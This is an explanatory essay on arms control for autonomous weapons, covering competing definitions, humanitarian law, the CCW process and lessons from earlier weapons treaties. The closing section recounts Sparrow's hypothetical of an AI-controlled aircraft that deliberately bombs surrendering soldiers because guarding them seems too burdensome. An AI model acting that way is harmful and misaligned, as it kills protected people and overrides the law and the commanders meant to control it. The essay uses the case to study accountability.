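# Arms control for autonomous weapons and the effect of national AI race narratives

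## What autonomous weapons are and how states agree to limit weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. States have discussed limits on them since 2013, mainly in Geneva, where the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, meet. Over much the same period, politicians and company executives in several countries have come to describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between nations. Seeing AI as a race gives states a reason to reject the restraint that a weapons agreement requires. The CCW parties' November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's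 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Whether talk of a race contributed to that opposition is a separate and harder question.

### One munition, two settings

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. Suppose an army buys one to destroy armoured vehicles, and the munition's software compares the camera image with a stored description of them. On one setting, the software sends a picture of any match to an operator, and the munition strikes only if the operator approves. On the other, a match triggers the dive without the operator's approval. The airframe, the warhead and most of the code are the same on both settings, but the munition is an autonomous weapon system only on the second.

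The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius, which can find, track and attack a target by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator merely supervises, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Russia's V2U can reportedly select and strike targets with no operator involved. Whether a human approves each target depends partly on the weapon's engineering and partly on how the army that owns it chooses to use it.

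A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because the pilot picks the target and fires. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions, also falls outside it because a person decides. Homing munitions are harder to classify because they steer themselves, sometimes after losing contact with the crew. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, treats them as non-autonomous because a person has already picked the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a pre-defined target, does not make a weapon autonomous.

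An autonomous weapon is one that senses heat, shape, movement or a radio signal and applies force when the reading fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. A weapon can work this way without AI, as a landmine does.

### Three definitions and what they cover

The American definition is almost word for word the same as the Red Cross one. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's internal policy on autonomy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". A system still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous". This category includes homing munitions, provided that crews use tactics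 that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen target. The American policy differs from the Red Cross definition in scope because it exempts mines.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) leaves the general definition open and lists five traits of an "unacceptable" system. Such a system carries a lethal payload; no human intervenes at any point in its task; nobody can terminate it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it learns, expanding its abilities beyond human expectations. China proposed a legal ban on systems with all five traits. Systems that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time would be acceptable, subject to regulation that each country designs for itself.

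Applied to weapons that already exist, and to the example above, the three texts give roughly these results.

| Weapon | Department of Defense | ICRC | China's proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition, operator approves each strike | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Same munition, no approval needed | Autonomous | Autonomous | Outside, unless it has all five traits |
| Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radar emitters | Arguably autonomous | Autonomous | Outside: it attacks one class of object |
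| Ship's close-in gun against incoming missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Outside: the crew can halt it |
| Mine that its victim sets off | Exempt from the policy | Autonomous, in rudimentary form | Outside: it does not learn |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Decision-support software | Not a weapon system | Not covered | Outside |

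The last column is empty. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that because a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, the ban would miss a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is itself developing. Customary law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so a ban that also requires four other traits would outlaw almost nothing that is lawful today. China replies that autonomy at one stage of an attack need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition would weaken legitimate defence and the peaceful use of a dual-use (civilian and military) technology. China is right that autonomy need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and a ship's gun that shoots down missiles is autonomous but not obviously objectionable. This supports a ban somewhat narrower than one on all autonomous weapons, but it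 doesn't justify a ban as narrow as this one.

Definitions differ largely because they serve different purposes. The Pentagon needs one to decide which programmes require senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The Red Cross wants to protect people from any weapon whose user cannot know what it will hit, so a mine matters to it as much as a drone. China uses its definition to mark out which weapons it would give up.

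States discuss autonomous weapons in a CCW body called the Group of Governmental Experts. Its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes "identify" in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* as one of the most debated issues of the week. Its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains the concern that the extra verb could narrow the category. A manufacturer might argue that a munition that selects and engages targets, but leaves identification to another system, falls outside it. The same revision dropped the text that defined "lethal", a word China regards as essential to keeping the talks within the treaty's purpose.

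Weapons aimed at groups of targets are also hard to classify. American policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade launching a swarm at such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it, and asks whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one if they have scattered by the time it arrives. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the expert group distinguishes between a group that the attackers have themselves determined and a class of objects from which the system selects targets. The tanks are a group determined by the attackers at launch, but become more like a class of objects as they scatter.

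### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every attack made with an autonomous weapon, although it does not mention these weapons by name. Three of its duties matter most.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian lorry is one only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC concludes that a target profile for tanks is far safer than one for lorries, because a tank's legal status will probably not change between launch and strike. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one shouldering a weapon to fire. The law protects the surrendering soldier from the moment of surrender.

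Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a loitering munition needs an operator's approval to strike, the operator can decline after seeing that the target tank has parked beside a block of flats. If it can strike without approval, the commander has to make the proportionality judgement before launch, for every strike that might occur anywhere in the search area while the munition is flying.

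The principle of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify targets, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's view, the law may oblige a commander to use another weapon or method if it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike. If a weapon can be set to require human approval before it strikes, an army that turns this setting off might therefore have to explain why.

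Lawyers disagree about what counts as a single "attack". The ICRC holds that each engagement of a target is a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so the legal assessment must be complete by then. If a whole day's flying counted as one attack, a commander could weigh the total military advantage against the total harm, and the advantage from other strikes might justify one that was disproportionate on its own. The ICRC would allow strikes to be justified together only if they serve a common objective, such as destroying an air-defence system.

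The ICRC derives from these duties what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. It would ban those whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. The others could be used only against objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, away from civilians. Much of this matches current practice, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, with an operator watching. They would therefore have to change less to accept the limits now than they would later if they keep widening the range of targets, as the ICRC believes they are doing.

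### What meaningful human control adds

The three duties concern the attack, while meaningful human control concerns how far the person behind it must understand the weapon, limit its use of force and be able to stop it. States have not agreed on a standard for this control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes a demanding one, under which a person who is formally "in the loop" must also be able to follow what the system is doing in real time, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the outcome.

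Even the approval setting can fail that test. If an operator has two seconds for each picture and has learned that the software is usually right, it is hard to say what pressing the button contributes.

Suppose the army uses the munition's other setting over empty desert for ten minutes, against tanks only, with a working abort command. Some would say this passes because the commander exercised control in advance by setting the limits. But Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that weapons may have to run at human speed to allow it. The main disagreement behind the slogan seems to me to be whether limits set in advance are enough, and choosing a different adjective will not settle it.

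Diplomats, however, rely on adjectives to describe the human role. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US officials described in 2016 as deliberately flexible. The Geneva draft, ThePrint reported in March 2026, proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control". Loose wording makes agreement easier but leaves unclear what the parties have agreed to. They also disagree about whether such requirements add anything to existing law. The ICRC finds a requirement of human judgment in existing law but wants a treaty to spell it out, while the United States and Russia, among others, say existing law is enough.

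### How a rule on weapons comes about

The CCW is a framework treaty whose prohibitions are contained in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the convention's humanitarian role "irreplaceable".

The process starts with a mandate, a decision by the parties about what a body may do. Under a negotiating mandate, the body negotiates a treaty. The expert group's mandate for 2026 was weaker. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging the nature of that instrument. States could therefore spend years on the wording of a rule before deciding whether it would be binding.

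The parties then negotiate a text and adopt it once they agree on the final wording. Each state must still consent before it is bound, usually by ratifying the text under its own constitution, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented, and it binds only the states that have done so. A political declaration is quicker because governments announce what they intend to do without these last steps. It is not legally binding, though a government that later changes its mind breaks its promise.

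The CCW's parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. By August 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 of the convention's 128 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. This majority cannot open negotiations if any other party objects. The Lieber Institute article describes the consensus rule as an effective veto that pushes agreements towards the lowest common denominator. Its defenders can answer that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. States frustrated with the rule can write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but they cannot make the objectors join.

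A state may block a protocol that it could decline to ratify, probably because a treaty still affects states that don't join it. The treaty can make a weapon disreputable, complicate joint operations with allies and give critics at home a rule to cite.

### Race narratives, arms races and ordinary competition

A race narrative describes AI as a contest between nations that one will win and the others will lose. This description may or may not be accurate. An arms race, in the strict sense, occurs when rival states build up or improve their weapons in response to each other. Speeches and strategy papers are evidence of a race narrative, but establishing that there is an arms race requires evidence from budgets and deployments, and some sign that one side's moves prompted the other's.

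An arms race and a race narrative can each exist without the other. If one army stops requiring an operator's approval for strikes by its loitering munitions because its rival has done so, and the rival responds by fielding more of them, they are in an arms race even if neither government calls it one. A minister can also promise to win the AI race while the army still requires a person to approve every strike.

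Commercial competition is also different, because companies compete for customers, several can prosper at once, and a government can regulate those on its own territory without asking a foreign rival to do the same. The distinction is less clear when firms such as Anduril sell to armies, and because race narratives tend to count a company's lead as its country's lead. Not every call for speed is part of a race narrative. Just Security quotes a 2026 White House memorandum that orders agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in warfighting. Those words alone state a policy, but they would be part of a race narrative if the reason given were that another country will otherwise win.

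States were reluctant to disarm first long before anyone talked of an AI race. The ICRC says anti-personnel mines have survived, and nuclear disarmament has not progressed, because military powers are unwilling to give up weapons before their potential adversaries do. A government may refuse limits on autonomous weapons for the same reason, so its refusal alone does not show that a race narrative was the cause.

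## What earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and other weapons show

States that were reluctant to disarm first have still agreed to limit some weapons, and in a few cases to destroy them. Supporters of limits on military AI cite those agreements as precedents, while sceptics cite the ones that collapsed. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a similar split over the nuclear treaties, which some commentators see as a guide to managing AI and others as a distraction from what is new about it. States usually compete in military technology with no agreed limits, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, so the few agreements that held are the ones that need explaining.

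### Gas: the Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, followed an earlier ban that had failed. In 1899 European states meeting at The Hague outlawed projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain retaliated with chlorine within months, and both sides were soon firing gas from artillery. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

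The 1925 protocol let states make and store gas, and it had no inspectors. Several powers, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. The United States did not join until 1975. Even so, the major powers hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Japan did use small amounts against China, which had no gas to retaliate with. Germany murdered people in gas chambers on a vast scale but did not use gas against armies that could retaliate. Chemical weapons returned to the battlefield in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. The protocol is still in force, though the much broader convention of 1993 has largely replaced it.

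### Nuclear weapons: the 1968 treaty and the American–Soviet limits

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty allows all parties to use nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and the five agree to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian plants aren't supplying a weapons programme.

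India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it. When the treaty opened for signature, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, but there are now nine. The treaty isn't the only reason, since bombs are also expensive and difficult to build. McNamara observes that the treaty has outlasted many of the agreements between Washington and Moscow.

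The US-Soviet agreements limited the two largest nuclear arsenals directly. SALT I, in 1972, froze the construction of launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year restricted missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START, in 1991, reduced the arsenals. Each side checked the 1972 agreements with its own satellites, while the INF Treaty added inspections on the ground. States have far more experience verifying nuclear agreements than any others. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones on other weapons since 1945: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that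 its parties have since abandoned.

Most of the bilateral arms control structure between the United States and Russia is gone. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, citing missiles in North Korea and Iran, and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. That left New START, a 2010 treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the two governments extended it unconditionally in 2021 for five years. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

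New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gave Moscow's account that Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington had preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

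The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev made the same statement in 1985, and it sets no limits on nuclear weapons.

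### Germs and chemicals: the conventions of 1972 and 1993

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further than the Geneva Protocol because it bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons as well as using them. Nearly all states now belong, though Israel does not. The convention has never had inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each held a veto. Even as it joined, the Soviet Union was building up a large secret biological weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. This shows that a great power could break an unverified ban for two decades. Inspectors might not have caught it, because a laboratory that grows pathogens for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines.

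The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 faced a similar difficulty, since industry uses many poisonous chemicals for ordinary purposes. They therefore banned chemicals according to purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that use. The ban therefore covers a newly invented poison at once.

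The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists that guide inspections. The first covers agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use. The third covers chemicals such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and factories now use in bulk to make plastics. The second covers chemicals between these two groups. Companies and governments declare what they make, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit to check. A party may also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

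Egypt and North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel signed it without ratifying. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 percent of declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. No other disarmament treaty has achieved nearly as much, but the Syrian government still used gas against its own people, both before and after it joined. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to the government's lack of the fear of retaliation that had restrained armies in the Second World War.

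### Blinding lasers: a ban before the weapon spread

By the early 1990s it seemed possible that armies would soon field lasers meant to blind soldiers permanently. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a fourth protocol, which prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to do this. It doesn't cover lasers that dazzle temporarily, or lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even though some of these can damage an eye. The protocol has no verification provisions. The United States, Russia and China have accepted it, and it remains in force. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that nobody had fielded such a weapon, although many armed forces could have built one.

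### Landmines: a treaty made outside the CCW

A 1980 CCW protocol allowed armies to use mines but required them to keep the mines away from civilians, for instance by marking minefields. Many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they were killing thousands of civilians. In 1992 six non-governmental organisations began a campaign for a complete ban.

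The CCW's parties considered banning anti-personnel mines in 1995, but they decide by consensus and only 14 states supported a ban. An amended protocol the following year still permitted the mines. The campaign for a ban had meanwhile met with the 14 governments alongside the talks to plan another route to one. In October 1996, 75 states gathered in Ottawa, where Canada challenged them to return within about a year to negotiate a treaty. In 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty.

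The Mine Ban Treaty forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It has no formal inspection regime, but parties must report on the destruction of their stocks. By 2022 it had 164 parties, which had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The stigma against the mines still had some effect on non-members. In 2014, for example, the United States promised not to use them outside the Korean peninsula, though the first Trump administration dropped that policy in 2020.

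The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, is losing members among the states that feel most threatened. Finland and Ukraine had already hinted at withdrawal in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine cannot withdraw while it is at war, so it declared the treaty suspended, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

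Countries negotiated the landmine ban outside the CCW in about a year, and it was stricter than consensus would have allowed. But when Russia used mines in Ukraine, its neighbours were bound by a ban that Russia, their likely enemy, had never accepted.

### When limits hold

Scharre and Lamberth group the conditions for successful arms control under desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable to a state if the weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a crisis or an arms race. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers keep them because no other weapon can replace them.

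The feasibility of an arms control agreement depends on whether states can see clearly what it forbids, obey it in wartime, find out whether others are obeying it, and bring in every country whose participation matters. The first two conditions explain why complete bans have tended to do better than rules about how to use a weapon. Before the Second World War, for example, states agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without warning. But merchant ships carried guns and could radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship, so a submarine that gave warning put itself in danger. Germany began to loosen its rules within weeks of the war starting, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

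Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. Scharre and Lamberth find little or no connection between this and whether states comply. An informal group that restricts exports of chemical and biological materials has worked fairly well since 1985, whereas states broke the binding gas ban of 1899 during the First World War. If they are right, whether an agreement on autonomous weapons is binding may matter less than which weapons it covers.

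This scheme is somewhat circular because its criteria come from the same history they explain. The criteria are also unweighted, so a reader who knows that a treaty failed can usually find one that explains the failure. The scheme works better as a checklist than for predicting results.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a narrower theory that is easier to test. An arms race costs both sides money and may leave them about where they started, so both would gain from an agreement to avoid it. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is fear of cheating, which a state could remove by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because inspectors would see more than what they came to inspect.

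In their model, one state (B) may arm in secret while another (A) watches. In each period B can pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of acquiring a new weapon. If B's attempt fails, A still detects it with probability *τ*. Peace under a deal saves the two sides a total value *S*, which A can use to reward B for complying and can withdraw on catching B out. *G* is what B gains from having the weapon, compared with its position after the deal breaks down. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future periods, a deal can deter secret arming only if

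[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the most that B can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses it if it succeeds, because a finished weapon becomes known, or if it fails and is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. If *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.1 (invented numbers), A must detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts in each period. If B could arm twice as fast (*λ* = 0.2) and nothing else changed, A would have to detect about 63 percent.

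Spies and satellites may be enough to reach that figure. If they aren't, B has to open its territory to A, but what A learns must not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Sometimes any openness that would reach the figure also reveals too much, and the two sides can't reach an agreement even though both would prefer one.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how inspections can threaten a leader's security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. To prove that he had no weapons, Saddam would have had to show his enemies how to reach him. The United States took the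 obstruction as evidence of weapons and invaded in 2003.

The INF negotiations were more successful. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer places. At one missile plant, a sensor let inspectors check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

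Coe and Vaynman calculate that the rivalries they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how much money was at stake, but not how much of it better inspection arrangements would have saved. The theory also applies less to bans on use, because an army attacked with gas can tell without inspectors that the other side has broken the Geneva Protocol.

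Openness and secrecy conflict less when an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. They also conflict less when the technology is confined to one part of the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors then see fewer unrelated secrets. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, since a battleship takes years to build and looks nothing like a cargo ship. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the NPT needs inspectors, but they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a nuclear plant.

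Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between 1964 and the early 1970s. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in silos and the space rockets did not, and SALT I succeeded without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to better satellite photographs, but both changes probably helped.

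Satellites themselves became harder to limit, and three rounds of American–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses relied on equipment in orbit that they did not want rivals to examine. In both respects, weapon software looks more like satellites than battleships.

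### Chemical weapons and blinding lasers compared

Gas and blinding lasers, which states have banned with some success, differ considerably on these criteria. Gas has real military value even against prepared troops, because it forces them to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing, and it is much more valuable against people without masks. A laser that blinds permanently gives an army little that a legal dazzling laser doesn't. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, *G* is larger for gas than for blinding lasers.

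Poison and blinding weapons both arouse horror, for reasons that aren't entirely logical. Scharre and Lamberth say it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one. But the ban on poison is ancient, and the ban on blinding fits a longer tradition of prohibiting injuries that serve no military purpose. Both bans are also simple to state and possible to obey in battle, unlike the submarine rules.

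A ban on blinding lasers seems harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. Modern armies use lasers throughout their equipment, so inspectors searching for blinding weapons would also see much of an army's other equipment, and the legal difference between a rangefinder and a blinding weapon depends on what the designer intended. Chemical weapons belong to a small, specialised part of the armed forces. But related chemicals are widely used in civilian industry, so the Chemical Weapons Convention needed lists and declarations, and chemical companies pressed for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets.

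A member state has used chemical weapons despite the treaty's elaborate inspection system, while no state has fielded blinding lasers, even though the protocol banning them has no inspections. Military value explains this contrast much better than verification does. It also makes the laser protocol, which some campaigners cite in support of a ban on autonomous weapons, a rather weak precedent. If armies never wanted blinding lasers very much, their restraint is little evidence of the protocol's strength, and armies do want autonomous weapons.

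### Whether rivalry prevented agreement

Rivals negotiated many of these treaties, so rivalry alone is not enough to prevent agreement. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after announcing the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using. The two superpowers also led the negotiation of several multilateral treaties, including those on outer space and the seabed.

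The number of treaties between enemies is weaker evidence than it seems, because friendly states have less reason to limit one another's weapons. Rivals may also sign for competitive reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims in arms control negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all of them in the ABM Treaty. A government can therefore want to win a competition with a rival and still want some limits on it.

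Sceptics think that hostility defeats arms control. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, mocks the assumption that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and adds that Washington has been reluctant to act on violations for fear of damaging negotiations. The Soviet biological programme fits this view very well, but the INF Treaty fits it badly, because the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of modern missiles and let American inspectors watch.

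The INF Treaty followed a change in the Soviet leadership, among other changes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Politburo under Gorbachev came to suspect that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Jane Vaynman has since developed the point in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement between adversaries possible. On this account, the prospects for a treaty between two states will rise and fall even if they remain rivals throughout.

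The number of rivals has probably mattered as much as how hostile they were. Scharre and Lamberth note that Cold War limits were easier to agree because only two powers had to consent, and that some of them collapsed over worries about third countries. Russia complained, and American strategists worried, that the INF Treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. New START has no successor partly because Washington wants to include China.

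Gas is a closer test because many of the same enemies faced the same choice in two wars, with a treaty against gas in force both times. In 1914 nobody knew what gas could do. By the following spring all sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had reported on a French gas shell that did not exist. Scharre and Lamberth think these reports may have been enough to make Germany develop gas, for fear of losing the race to a weapon that might end the war. Hostility was at least as great in 1939, but each side now had stocks of gas to retaliate with, and no general staff still believed that gas would decide the outcome.

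## The first decade of talks on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2021

Campaigners against autonomous weapon systems wanted a ban before armies had the weapons. States had done this with blinding lasers but not with gas. The campaigners hoped governments would find it easier to give up something they did not yet own. But this timing made the argument harder to settle, because much of it concerned machines that nobody had built.

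### How the question reached the CCW

Four academics, among them the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and called for talks on prohibiting autonomous weapons. The idea reached a wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The report urged states to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", including those with a human supervisor if the supervision was too limited to matter. It said that no such weapon existed yet but cited precursors, such as a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea. The robot could detect a person two miles away by day, and it reportedly had an automatic mode in which it could decide to fire. Two days after the report was published, the Pentagon issued the first version of its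 directive on autonomy in weapons.

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Human Rights Watch (2013), which coordinated the campaign, warned that investment and new military doctrine would soon make the weapons impossible to stop. The same month, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the milder proposal that each state suspend testing, production, transfer and use until governments had agreed on a framework (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013). States debated the report at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May, the first time they had discussed the subject in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). Britain opposed a moratorium, arguing that existing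 law was enough.

Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, thought disarmament diplomats should handle the subject. In a speech published by VCDNP (2018), a Vienna research centre, Kane recalled pressing governments to move it out of the human rights bodies. Sixteen countries then supported taking it to the CCW. France, which was about to chair the convention's meetings, proposed three days of informal talks, and on 15 November 2013 the parties agreed to four, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). The United States, Russia, China and Israel were among the 117 parties that accepted, Just Security reported. The move brought the main military powers into the talks but also gave each a veto. The Human Rights Council can act by majority vote, but it can't write a weapons treaty.

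Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the parties created the expert group. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled for lack of money, and the group met that November instead.

Meanwhile, researchers and executives urged diplomats to move faster. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They predicted a global arms race if any major power pressed ahead with developing such weapons. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the parties to the CCW, asking them to prevent an arms race and warning, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, of war "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". Both groups cited the risk of a race as a reason for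 restraint, but politicians soon cited it as a reason against restraint.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The AI does this by decision rather than malfunction, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that armies may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and he asks who that would be in this case.

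Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they took care and warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong people. A machine that learns will also make choices they could neither predict nor control. The officer who sent the aircraft didn't control its choice either, so punishing the officer would be unjust. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. If it could suffer, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its reason for building it. Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be held responsible for them.

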